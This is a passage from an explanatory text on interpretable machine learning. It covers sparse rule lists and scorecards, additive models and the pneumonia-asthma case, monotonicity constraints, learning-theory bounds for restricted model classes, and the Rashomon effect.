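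Requiring each rule to settle at least 1% of cases can also exclude accurate rules. Among 10,000 past borrowers, a group of 80 people with unusual but sound finances can't have a rule of its own, even if the rule would be right about every one of them.

Decision trees raise the same problem in a harder form. Standard programs build them greedily, choosing the question that helps most at the top of the tree, then the best question below it, and never going back to replace a bad one. On a classic test problem, Rudin and colleagues report that a greedy tree with 16 end points was right on 69.4% of new cases, while a tree from GOSDT, an exact method, had nine end points and was right on 73.2%. In 2021 exact methods took about ten minutes for thousands of cases with tens of yes-or-no inputs, and the time can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT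 Second* (2025) describes a compromise that searches thoroughly down to a chosen depth and fills in the branches below greedily.

### Whole-number risk scores

A scorecard that a doctor or loan officer adds up by hand needs small whole numbers. To find the points b₁, b₂, and so on, a method minimises

average of log(1 + exp(−y·s)) + λ × (number of non-zero points)

where s = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … is a person's total, y is +1 or −1 for the two outcomes, and every b is a whole number from −10 to 10. The first part is the logistic loss, which punishes confident mistakes heavily. A total of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88% for the outcome +1. The loss is then about 0.13 if this outcome occurs and about 2.13 if it doesn't.

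Fitting ordinary weights and then rounding them to whole numbers can distort a score. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a model with two large weights, such as 5.3 and 6.1, and many small ones near 0.3. Rounding turns the small weights into zeros, so a person who has ten characteristics weighted 0.3 each loses 3 points.

The RiskSLIM algorithm searches the whole-number scores directly. Standard software for whole-number problems can't handle the curved logistic loss, so RiskSLIM replaces the curve with flat pieces that touch it from below. The software solves this easier problem, allowing fractions. If the answer contains a fraction, say 3.4 points for debt, the algorithm splits the problem into one with at most 3 points and one with at least 4. If the answer has only whole numbers, the algorithm adds another flat piece there to tighten the approximation. According to Rudin and colleagues,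 the method takes up to an hour for thousands of cases and tens of inputs, which is slow for someone who wants to adjust the constraints and try again.

One scorecard screens for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 if it is at least 40, and loses 6 for being female. Patients who score above 1 should be tested. A slim woman of 65 with high blood pressure scores 2, so she qualifies. The points are whole numbers to make them easier to add, not because of anything about the disease. But the form of the score does imply a medical claim, because high blood pressure adds the same 4 points for men and women.

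### Additivity and its exceptions

That claim is additivity, and a generalized additive model makes it without requiring straight lines or whole numbers. For a probability p and inputs x₁ to x_k, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

The left side is the log odds. Adding 1 to it multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Each f is a curve fitted to the data, and β₀ sets the average level.

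The traditional method fits one curve at a time to whatever the others leave unexplained, and cycles through the curves until they stop changing. A newer method builds each curve from many small decision trees that use only that curve's input. These curves can have sudden jumps, which smoother methods tend to flatten.

Additivity rules out interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another, as when debt is dangerous only for people with insecure jobs. Interactions can be included by adding a few terms of the form f_ij(x_i, x_j), each of which a reader can view as a heat map with one input on each axis. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) first fit the best additive model, then rank every pair of inputs by how well it explains the remaining errors. Their data on pneumonia patients had 46 inputs and so 1,035 possible pairs. They kept ten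 pairs, based on tests on held-out data.

One of the ten pairs was age and cancer. Among patients without cancer, the risk of death rose with age, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest. Caruana and colleagues suggest that this reflects the difference between childhood and adult cancers. Adding the ten pairs raised the AUC only from 0.854 to 0.858. A small overall gain can hide a large correction for a small group such as young cancer patients, so knowledge of the disease is a reason to add an interaction even when the AUC barely changes.

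### Monotonicity as a fact and as an ethical rule

A monotonicity constraint, such as the debt rule, is easy to enforce in an additive model. Rudin and colleagues describe building a curve from steps, each adding an amount c once the input passes some threshold. If every c is zero or more, the curve cannot fall.

In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) use curves made of straight segments between 20 points. Each training step moves the points slightly to reduce the loss. If a step breaks the monotonicity constraint, the method moves the points to the nearest arrangement that satisfies it. For example, if the curve must never decrease, heights of 1, 3 and 2 become 1, 2.5 and 2.5.

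Statisticians have long used monotonicity to put prior knowledge into a model and reduce overfitting. Wang and Gupta also propose it as an ethical rule, under which a better record must never count against a person, nor should being worse off. They call the rule deontological because it limits how the model may treat each individual, whereas most fairness measures compare results between groups.

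Wang and Gupta show that ordinary methods easily break the rule. In one experiment, a neural network predicted which law students would pass the bar exam from their admission test score and college grades. For students with a test score of 15, it predicted a higher chance of passing with a grade average of 2.7 than with one of 3.5. In another, an unconstrained additive model predicted defaults among 30,000 credit-card users in Taiwan, and it gave people five or six months behind on their bills a lower risk than people two or three months behind. Only 122 people in the training data were three or more months behind, so the curve followed noise. In a third experiment, which ranked requests for school funding, they required the model to favour poorer schools and projects that reach more students.

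| Task in Wang and Gupta | Measure on test data | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, 2 inputs | Accuracy | 94.89% | 94.97% |
| Credit default, 2 inputs | Accuracy | 81.55% | 81.60% |
| Credit default, 24 inputs | Accuracy | 82.02% | 80.86% |
| School funding, 2 inputs | AUC | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| School funding, 28 inputs | AUC | 0.746 | 0.746 |

Only the larger credit model visibly loses accuracy, making about 70 more mistakes on 6,000 test cases. Wang and Gupta attribute this to chance because accuracy on the training data barely changed, but a single random split of the data is not enough to tell whether they are right.

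The credit rule is based on a plausible fact about borrowers, that longer arrears mean higher risk, so it should help where data are scarce. The school rule, that poorer schools should rank higher, is a value judgment and would still apply even if those schools' projects were less likely to attract donors. Wang and Gupta accept that an ethical rule may lower measured accuracy when the labels are biased. They illustrate this with invented résumé scores from reviewers who marked down the oldest candidates. A model that never penalises experience will rightly give different scores.

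A rule can also conflict with accurate data. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a grade average of 2.7. If its graduates did well on the bar exam, the true pass rate would have a bump at 2.7. The monotonic model flattens the bump, which keeps students elsewhere from being penalized for earning a 3.0 instead of a 2.7 but discards a real pattern. Recording each student's university would address the cause of the bump.

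The rule compares only people who are alike in every other input, so groups can still have different average scores. Suppose a college's score depends on a student's family income and on whether she has many after-school activities. Poorer students score 0.7 with many activities and 0.3 with few, and richer students score 0.6 and 0.2. Poorer students score higher in each comparison, but if 80% of richer students and 20% of poorer ones have many activities, richer students average 0.52 and poorer students 0.38.

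Wang and Gupta prove that this reversal is limited, since the richer group's average can be at most C times the poorer group's, where C is the largest ratio between the shares of the two groups that have the same other inputs. Here C is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the guarantee is weak. In the school-funding test with all 28 inputs, the largest gap in favour of less poor schools fell from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points, but it was already tiny. Wang and Gupta also note that the rule can't be applied directly to inputs without an order, such as addresses, and that other inputs may still act as proxies.

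### Causal structure

Knowledge of causes can determine which inputs a model may use. The simplest form is a hard constraint that f may depend only on a list of permitted inputs. Rudin describes a case where such a list would have helped. A neural network that read chest X-rays was picking up the word "portable", which was printed on some images and identified the type of machine. A model that relies on the type of machine can fail when a hospital buys new equipment. Someone who knew how the images were produced could have covered the text before training.

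Where science supplies an equation, the constraint can be much tighter. Suppose a quantity changes over time according to f′(t) = a·f(t) + b·t + c, with a, b and c known. Rudin and colleagues describe neural networks g that train on the penalty

(g′(t) − a·g(t) − b·t − c)²

at many chosen times t. The penalty is soft, but it can guide the network even without any recorded outcomes. They call such models interpretable in the sense that they follow the laws of physics, although a reader still couldn't trace the network's calculations.

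Lending and medicine rarely have such equations. They do have partial knowledge of the route by which an input affects the outcome, which some definitions of fairness also rely on. One route runs through other people's decisions. If x describes a patient and t a treatment, the death rate in hospital records is

P(death | x) = sum over treatments t of P(death | x, t) × P(t | x)

The last factor is the doctors' choice of treatment. A model fitted to the records learns the illness and the doctors' habits together, so its predictions hold only while those habits stay the same.

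### The asthma patients who seemed safer

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum.

One team in the project worked with if-then rules, and its system produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana and colleagues explain that this pattern was truly in the records because doctors knew pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma often sought help sooner.

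Invented numbers show why the pattern was dangerous. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and 25% die at home, and doctors send 95% to intensive care. The records then show a death rate of

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%

If 11% of all patients die, but asthmatic patients die less often because of the treatment they receive in hospital, a model will rank asthmatic patients among the safest. A hospital that follows this ranking will send them home, where their risk of death is 25%. The model is accurate for past patients, but using it changes the treatment that the predictions depended on.

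The researchers assumed that the neural networks contained the same pattern. They could have fixed it, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they had no way to know what else was wrong with them. They chose logistic regression for the trial despite its lower accuracy. The logistic regression model also had the asthma fault, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

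Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with ten interactions to 14,199 of the project's patients. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so on this data set the readable model was also the most accurate. Its graph for asthma again showed lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract on Caruana's work, the earlier rule system had no rule about chest pain, and nobody had noticed the problem until they saw the graphs. A short, readable list of rules can therefore leave out the patterns that a reviewer most needs to see.

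Other graphs exposed faults in how hospitals recorded the data. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

Each graph in the model averages zero over the training patients, so an expert can delete one without shifting the overall level of predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The readable graph only showed that something was odd, but someone had to know about intensive care to recognize it as a fault and to know which way to correct it.

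A monotonicity rule would have prevented the fault from the start. Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so in the additive part of the model the rule "asthma never lowers risk" means that its weight w must be at least zero. A negative w fits the records best, so the best permitted value is zero, and the model would have treated asthmatic patients like otherwise similar patients without asthma. The rule would also have to cover any interaction that involves asthma.

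This is safer than a negative weight, but still too low for patients whose risk at home is well above average. The model may also learn the same pattern from another input. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input and retraining changes the graphs of correlated inputs. The data include wheezing, and a model that can't lower the risk for asthma might lower it for wheezing instead, unless the doctors constrain that too.

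Imposing the rule first would also have hidden the effect of intensive care. A weight of zero suggests that the input doesn't matter, so nobody who saw it would have looked for that effect. Fitting the model without the rule and reading its graphs alerts doctors to the problem, and adding the rule afterwards protects against it.

The right constraint also depends on how the model will be used. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under the usual care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The same slides use monotonicity to repair the age graph, where risk appeared to fall after age 100. This constraint corrects for scarce data, since very few patients were older than 95.

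### How a wrong constraint shows itself

A residual is the recorded outcome minus the prediction. If a model fits, residuals average about zero in any sizeable group of cases. If a constraint is wrong, the average residual is consistently above or below zero in some groups.

Suppose a bank lends to four equally large groups of borrowers, divided by whether their debt is high or low and whether their job is secure or insecure. The true default rate is 30% among those with high debt and an insecure job and 10% in each of the other three groups. The bank fits a model that must add separate percentage points for debt and for job security.

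| Group | True rate | Best additive prediction | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt, secure job | 10% | 5% | +5 |
| Low debt, insecure job | 10% | 15% | −5 |
| High debt, secure job | 10% | 15% | −5 |
| High debt, insecure job | 30% | 25% | +5 |

The residuals average zero across all high-debt borrowers and across all borrowers with insecure jobs, so an analyst who checks one input at a time will find nothing wrong. The fault appears only when she checks pairs of inputs, which is why Caruana and colleagues' method searches for interactions in the residuals of the additive model.

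Other constraints produce different error patterns when they are wrong. If a sparsity constraint removes an input that matters, the residuals rise or fall with that input. A false monotonicity rule typically produces a flat stretch in the curve, with predictions too low at one end and too high at the other. Such patterns can arise by chance in a small data set, so an analyst should check whether they recur in data held back from training.

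A pattern in the residuals shows that the constraint conflicts with the records, but not which of them is wrong. With the asthma weight held at zero, the model would predict more deaths among asthmatic patients than the hospitals recorded. The residuals would look just like those from a false constraint, and loosening the constraint would improve accuracy on every test set drawn from the same hospitals. More records of the same kind would only confirm the pattern. Finding out which is wrong would require data from asthmatic patients whom doctors had left without intensive care, and Caruana notes in his 2017 slides that collecting such data would be unethical.

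## Learning theory: what a smaller model class costs and saves

When a bank has few records, even a false constraint can improve its predictions. The constraint builds a lasting error into the model, but it also leaves fewer candidate models, so the bank is less likely to pick one that fits past records by luck. Learning theory lets the bank quantify this trade-off, although it provides guarantees rather than forecasts.

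### Two sources of error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, apply the theory to readable models without defining "readable". They start from any class H and assume only that somebody can judge whether each model in it is readable. The models judged readable form a subset H_I. The method then returns the model with the fewest training mistakes, either from all of H or from H_I alone.

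Write L*(H) for the lowest error rate of any model in H, and h for the model that the method returns. Then

L(h) = L*(H) + [L(h) − L*(H)]

The first term is the approximation error, the error of the best model in the class regardless of the amount of data. The bracket is the estimation error, the extra error from choosing a model using limited data. Removing models cannot lower the approximation error, because the best model in H_I was already in H, but it usually lowers the estimation error. Accuracy falls, stays the same or rises depending on which error changes more, as in these invented percentages.

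| | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful data, all models | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Plentiful data, readable models that miss a real pattern | 15 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| Plentiful data, readable models that miss very little | 10.5 | 0.5 | 11 |
| Scarce data, all models | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Scarce data, readable models that miss a real pattern | 15 | 2 | 17 |

The readable class that misses a pattern is much less accurate than the larger class when data are plentiful, but more accurate when data are scarce. Dziugaite and colleagues use this to explain why some researchers report that readable models reduce accuracy while others report that they improve it, and why both can be right about their own data.

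The analysis assumes that the judgment of what is readable does not depend on the training data. What the bank already knew about lending before it opened its files meets this condition. Rudin's analyst reads a fitted model, finds a fault and trains again, which violates the condition unless she works on separate data. Her method may well be better, but in that case these guarantees don't cover it.

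### A guarantee in numbers

To put a number on the estimation error, start with a single classifier fixed in advance. Its training error on m cases differs from its true error by more than ε with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2mε²), a standard result that Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) use in their lecture notes. With |H| classifiers, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most |H| times as large. Setting that probability equal to δ and solving for ε gives

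ε = √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m))

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class has a training error within ε of its true error. Training error may therefore understate the chosen model's true error by up to ε and overstate the best model's by up to ε. The method can choose the wrong model only if the two true errors differ by at most 2ε, so the estimation error is at most 2ε.

If a scorecard gives each input a whole number of points from −10 to 10 and has a fixed pass mark, three inputs allow 21³ = 9,261 scorecards, or about 10^4. Thirty inputs allow about 5 × 10^39, close to 10^40. For 10^4 models, 2,000 loans and δ = 0.05, the two logarithms add up to 12.9. Dividing by 4,000 and taking the square root gives 0.057, and doubling that gives 0.11.

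| Limit on estimation error | 2,000 loans | 200,000 loans |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 models | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 10^40 models | 0.31 | 0.031 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.020 |

With 2,000 loans, the smaller class keeps the better guarantee as long as the restriction adds less than about 20 percentage points of approximation error. With 200,000 loans, the restriction can add only about 2 points. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, the limit grows with the logarithm of the class size, so a class 10^36 times larger has a limit less than three times as high.

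These figures are bounds that hold even for the least favourable population of borrowers. For most populations, the real estimation errors are much smaller. If both scorecards had estimation errors of one or two points, a restriction that added five points of approximation error would make predictions worse, even though its guarantee was better.

Dziugaite and colleagues describe a case where the simple bound is especially misleading. When a class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to C/m instead of √(C/m), where C measures how flexible the class is and m is the number of records. Suppose there are 10,000 records, and C is 100 for the full class and 10 for the readable one. If only the full class contains a nearly perfect model, its bound is 0.01, ignoring constants, while the bound for the readable class is about 0.03. The restriction then worsens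 the guarantee for both kinds of error.

### Which restrictions save the most

We can use the same formula to compare how much different kinds of knowledge lower the limit. Suppose the bank knows that only three of its thirty inputs matter, but not which three, and lets the method choose them. That allows at most 38 million scorecards, and the limit with 2,000 loans is 0.15, up from 0.11 when the bank knows which three matter. Suppose instead that the bank keeps all thirty inputs but knows the direction of each one, so that no input can get negative points. About 10^31 scorecards remain, and the limit falls only from 0.31 to 0.28.

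Most of the saving therefore comes from the limit on length, which helps the reader but has little to do with borrowers. Thirty true facts about borrowers save three points. The rule that encodes them may add very little approximation error, and it adds none if the best scorecard already satisfies it.

Requiring monotonicity reduces the need for data even less when it isn't combined with a scorecard. In *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) study classifiers that must be monotonic but may otherwise take any shape. For three or more inputs, their error bound shrinks only as m^(−1/d), where m is the number of records and d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, a bank would need 2^10 = 1,024 times as many records to halve the bound. A rule like "more debt never lowers risk" can protect people from absurd decisions, but on its own it does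 little to make up for a shortage of data.

### Modelling the whole process

A bank could also go much further and model how its applicants' files come about. *Naive Bayes* is a method of this kind. It estimates how common each characteristic is among past defaulters and among those who repaid, and assumes that the characteristics are independent within each of the two groups. The log odds of default are then

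log(P(default) / P(repay)) + sum over inputs i of log(P(xᵢ | default) / P(xᵢ | repay))

Logistic regression also classifies with a weighted sum, so it chooses among the same linear rules as naive Bayes. It models only the label and picks the weights that best predict the label, whereas naive Bayes sets the weights using its assumption about how the data were generated.

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares logistic regression with naive Bayes. With unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes, because it finds the best linear rule and naive Bayes may not. But logistic regression may need a number of training examples proportional to n, the number of inputs, while naive Bayes can come close to the error it would reach with unlimited data using a number proportional to log n. Going from 10 inputs to 1,000 multiplies the requirement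 for logistic regression by 100 and the requirement for naive Bayes by 3.

The logarithm arises for the same reason as in the bound above. Naive Bayes estimates about 2n separate probabilities, each a simple share of past borrowers, and the chance that any of them is far off grows only in proportion to their number. Accurate probabilities don't guarantee accurate decisions, so Ng and Jordan also assume that the evidence for or against default is clear enough for most applicants that small errors in the estimates rarely change a decision. This tends to hold when a fixed share of the inputs is relevant.

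They tested the prediction on 15 public data sets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. Naive Bayes typically did better with few examples, and logistic regression then caught up or overtook it, except on a few data sets, most of them small. In *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, Xue and Titterington use further data and simulations to question the claim that there are two distinct regimes. The original proof also assumes that logistic regression minimises the number of training mistakes, which the usual software doesn't do. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) repeats the analysis with the logistic loss and again finds that the number of examples needed is at most proportional to n.

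When the independence assumption is true, naive Bayes and logistic regression end with the same classifier, according to teaching slides from the University of Wisconsin, so the assumption does no harm in the long run. When it is false, more data does not remove the error it causes. Suppose the odds of default are 1 to 5, and late payments are three times as common among defaulters as among those who repay. One report of late payments raises the odds to 3 to 5, or 38%. If a second credit bureau reports the same late payments, naive Bayes multiplies by three again and reaches 9 to 5, or 64%, so an applicant whom the bank should have approved looks more likely than not to default. Logistic regression can avoid this by giving each report half the weight.

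Independence in the process also restricts the shape of the model, which connects it to the additive models described earlier. Varando, Bielza and colleagues (2018), in *Markov Property in Generative Classifiers*, prove this for inputs that take a limited number of values. Let f be the log odds of default, with debt and job security each coded 0 or 1. If the two are independent among defaulters and among those who repay, given the other inputs, then

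f(1,1) + f(0,0) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) = 0

which means that debt and job security don't interact. A bank that knew of such an independence could justify an additive model from the process itself. In the earlier example, where 30% of borrowers with high debt and an insecure job defaulted and 10% of everyone else did, the left-hand side is 1.35, so the two inputs cannot be independent in both groups. The converse fails: an additive f is compatible with independent inputs, but also with dependent ones. A scorecard that fits well is therefore not evidence that the inputs arose independently.

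### When training misses the best model in the class

So far the method has picked the model with the fewest training mistakes. Few methods do this directly, because the count of mistakes jumps as the model changes, which makes it hard to minimise. Most minimise a substitute loss instead. Let s be an applicant's score, with approval at zero or above, and let y be 1 if she repays and −1 if she doesn't. Besides the logistic loss used for risk scores, common choices are the exponential loss, exp(−ys), and the hinge loss, which is the larger of 0 and 1 − ys.

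If the class contains a classifier as accurate as the best possible one, minimising any of these losses approaches the best possible accuracy as the data grow. Kitagawa and colleagues point out that this condition is hard to defend when the class is restricted for readability or fairness rather than because of beliefs about how the data arose. They prove that when such a constraint restricts only the classifier's decisions, minimising the hinge loss still leads to the best classifier in the restricted class, while minimising the other common losses may not.

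A made-up example with 100 applicants shows how this happens.

| Time in current job | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 19 |
| Medium | 50 | 15 |
| Long | 30 | 27 |

Without constraints, the bank should refuse only the medium group, which gives 19 mistakes. Suppose it has promised that more time in a job will never turn an approval into a refusal. The best rule it can still use approves only the long group and makes 37 mistakes, while approving everyone makes 39. The bank can no longer approve the short group and refuse the medium group, so it must choose which of the two to get right.

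Getting the short group right avoids 19 − 1 = 18 mistakes, and getting the medium group right avoids 35 − 15 = 20. Getting a group right reduces exponential loss by 1 − 2√(p(1 − p)) per person, where p is the group's chance of repaying. The reduction is 11.3 in total for the short group and 4.2 for the medium group, so the method approves everyone. Logistic loss leads to the same choice. Both losses reward confident correct scores, and the short group allows a very confident one. With scores limited to between −1 and 1, the reductions in hinge loss are 18 and 20, the same as the reductions in mistakes.

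Minimising the hinge loss can also fail to find the better rule when the shape of the score is restricted. If the score must be a linear function of time in the job, coded 0, 1 and 2, minimising the hinge loss also leads to approving everyone. So does ordinary logistic regression, which gives each group a predicted chance of repaying between 57% and 64%. A linear score could produce the better rule, but minimising either loss does not lead to it.

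Kitagawa and colleagues show that minimising the hinge loss again gives the best permitted classifier if the score may be any monotonic function, and that a linear programme can then find it efficiently. But the minimisation has to be exact. In their counterexample, half of all people should get a positive prediction and half a negative one, but the monotonicity rule doesn't let the first half score higher than the second. The best permitted rules treat everyone alike and are wrong half the time. Scores of −1/n for the first half and 1/n for the second make every prediction wrong, even though their hinge loss is within 1/n of the minimum.

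This problem affects some of the readable models described earlier. CORELS avoids it by counting mistakes directly, but RiskSLIM minimises the logistic loss and can run into it. When a restricted model does badly in a comparison, its class may contain a better model that the training method did not find.

### Short formulas can be harder to find

Finding the best model in a restricted class can also take far more computing, even when the restriction adds no approximation error. Dziugaite and colleagues take an example from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook. Suppose there are three lists of conditions on n yes-or-no facts, and the right rule is to approve anyone who meets every condition on at least one list. Such a rule is readable, and a number of examples roughly proportional to n is enough to identify a good rule of this form.

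No algorithm can reliably find one in time that grows only as a power of n, unless RP = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

The task becomes easy if the answer may take a longer form. Any such rule is equivalent to a list of clauses that must all be true, each of the form "a or b or c" with one condition from each of the three lists. Three lists of four conditions become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 clauses. The algorithm starts with every possible clause, about 64,000 for 20 facts, and deletes any that an approvable applicant in the data fails to satisfy. If a perfect three-list rule exists, the remaining clauses make no training mistakes. But thousands of clauses may remain, and the guarantee now requires a number of examples proportional to n³.

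The bank therefore needs more computing time to find a short rule, or more data to learn a long one that is harder to read. The hardness result concerns the worst case as n grows, and exact searches such as CORELS solve many problems of moderate size. The result also depends on the form of the constraint, since monotonicity alone leads to a linear programme. Still, it helps explain why a company may search in good faith and fail to find an accurate, readable model that exists.

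### Large classes with a soft preference

The strongest objection to all of this is that the bank need not exclude any models. Wilson calls hard restrictions "not only unnecessary, they are arguably undesirable", because reality may always contain something that the restricted class leaves out. He supports his soft bias towards simple models with a bound that replaces the size of the class with a weight P(h) for each model. The bank sets the weights before it sees the data, and they add up to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

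true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

Suppose the bank divides half of the weight equally among 10^4 simple models and the other half equally among 10^40 complicated ones. With 2,000 loans and δ = 0.05, the allowance added to the training error is 5.7 points for a simple model and 15.5 for a complicated one. Banning the complicated models would reduce the allowance for a simple one by only 0.2 points, to 5.5. If the bank keeps them, it can still choose a complicated model when its training error is more than about 10 points lower than a simple model's, which is when the complicated model has the better guarantee.

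The same reasoning applies to very large neural networks, because a model that compresses into a small file can receive a large weight however many parameters it had before compression. Wilson cites one such bound, which guarantees with 95% probability that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6% of the images in a standard test. Bounds based only on the size or flexibility of the whole class can't explain such results, because these networks can also fit random labels.

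Wilson also gives evidence on constraints based on knowledge of the data-generating process. The properties of a molecule don't change when it is rotated, so a designer can build this symmetry into a network (a hard constraint) or only encourage it (a soft one). Networks with the soft constraint often did as well as those with the hard one, and learned near-perfect symmetry from very little data. They did much better than the hard-constrained networks when the symmetry was only approximate or absent. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), on language learning in neural networks, likewise concludes that soft constraints within the model class matter more than the hard limits of the class.

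In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi, Wilson and colleagues dispute the argument that every problem needs its own specialised model class. No-free-lunch arguments average over every possible labelling, and nearly all labellings are random noise that no short program can reproduce. Real data are far more regular, so a general preference for simplicity can succeed on many different problems. To test this, they arranged tabular data as images and gave them to a network designed for photographs. The network predicted well even though the arrangement had no visual meaning.

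Goldblum and colleagues add that even choosing between classes takes little expertise. If a bank used 20,000 held-back cases to pick the best of 100 million models, the chosen model's error on those cases would be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error, with a probability above 99%. They also observe that beliefs about how data arise shouldn't depend on how much data there is. Collecting more loan records doesn't make borrowers more complicated, so a bank that allows only three-input scorecards because it has 2,000 loans is basing the restriction on its sample size rather than on a belief about borrowers.

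This is a convincing case against restricting the model class purely for accuracy. It is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem described earlier, which shows only that each method fails on some problem. Goldblum and colleagues accept that a method needs preferences of some kind but deny that these have to be specific to lending.

It doesn't change the case for readability, because "simple" in these bounds means that the model fits in a short file, and a network that compresses well is still unreadable. A bank could instead give the extra weight to readable models and learn how much accuracy it loses by using only those. But training can still select an unreadable model under a soft preference, so a bank that has promised every applicant a rule she can follow has to exclude unreadable models entirely.

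The bounds also assume that new cases come from the same population as the records and that the recorded labels are the right target. In the pneumonia data, asthmatic patients did die less often, because they had received intensive care. A soft preference against that pattern weakens as records accumulate. In the scorecard example, a complicated model needs a training error about 10 points lower to be chosen with 2,000 cases, but only about 1 point lower with 200,000. A large enough hospital database would therefore outweigh the doctors' correct knowledge that asthma raises the risk, and by the bounds' measure this would be an improvement.

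## Theory of many equally good models

A bank cannot use learning theory to determine whether a readable class contains a model as good as the best unreadable one, and a search for such a model may fail. Rudin and her colleagues have therefore looked for ways to tell in advance whether the search is worthwhile. Their main clue is the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the data about equally well.

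### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, define the Rashomon set of a class F as every model f in F that satisfies

training loss of f ≤ lowest training loss in F + θ

where θ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set. Suppose a bank is choosing among the 9,261 whole-number scorecards with three inputs, the best one misclassifies 20% of past loans, and θ is two percentage points. Every scorecard that misclassifies at most 22% is then in the set. If there are 93 of these, the ratio is about 1%.

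The ratio also depends on how the analyst counts models. A formula that includes age in both years and days can split the same effect between two weights in infinitely many ways, which adds models but no new predictions. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, an earlier version of the same paper, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) therefore also count distinct patterns of predictions, treating models with identical predictions on the training data as one.

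### When a large set contains a simple model

The easiest result to follow treats the simple models as a random sample from a more flexible class. Suppose a share r of the flexible class is good, meaning nearly as accurate as the best flexible model on the whole population of borrowers. The chance that k randomly chosen models are all bad is then about (1 − r)^k, which is about half a percent for r = 1% and k = 526. The bank can therefore search only the simple class and expect to find a good model. However, it can never check the assumption about r, because it can't measure accuracy on the whole population. Semenova and colleagues also accept that real simple classes are not random samples.

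The measured ratios are far below 1%. The experiments used 38 public data sets, with decision trees seven questions deep as the flexible class and θ set to five percentage points. Even the ratios described as large were around 10^−37 percent. At that ratio, a random sample would need about 5 × 10^39 models to have a 99% chance of containing a good one, roughly as many as there are whole-number scorecards with thirty inputs. The argument therefore works only if simple models are much more likely to be good than models picked at random.

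Their main theorem relies on simple models being close to good ones, rather than on chance. It assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that if two models' predictions differ by at most δ, their losses differ by at most K × δ for some fixed K, and that every good model in the flexible class has a simple model within δ of it. If each model is a point and we pack as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as possible into the Rashomon set, each ball contains a simple model. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as balls.

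The result depends mostly on the assumption that simple models lie close to flexible ones. Suppose the best flexible model has a loss of 0.20, K is 1 and δ is 0.02. The simple model closest to it has a loss of at most 0.22, however many other good models there are. The size of the set of good models matters when simple models approximate flexible ones less closely than this but the loss stays low over a wide region.

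Mathematicians have proved for many pairs of function classes that functions in one class can closely approximate those in the other, though a close approximation need not be readable. In one case that Semenova and colleagues list, any function that ranges from 0 to 1 has an approximation within 0.02 that takes only 25 values. But each value may apply to a group of borrowers that nobody could describe briefly.

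They also offer a practical test. They ran five standard methods, from logistic regression to random forests, on the 38 data sets. Where the Rashomon ratio was large, the methods' results were within about five percentage points of each other, and their errors on new data were close to their training errors. Running standard methods is much easier than finding the best scorecard, so a bank can run them first and search for a scorecard if the results are similar. This is useful advice, but five points is a generous margin. A bank whose best model misjudges 20% of applicants is unlikely to consider a model that misjudges 25% equally good.

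### From noise to simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why data on lending, health and crime so often allow many good models. Their explanation starts with noise in the labels. Suppose a model is wrong about a share e of people, and chance then flips a share ρ of the labels. Measured against the new labels, the model's error is

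(1 − ρ)·e + ρ·(1 − e) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)·e

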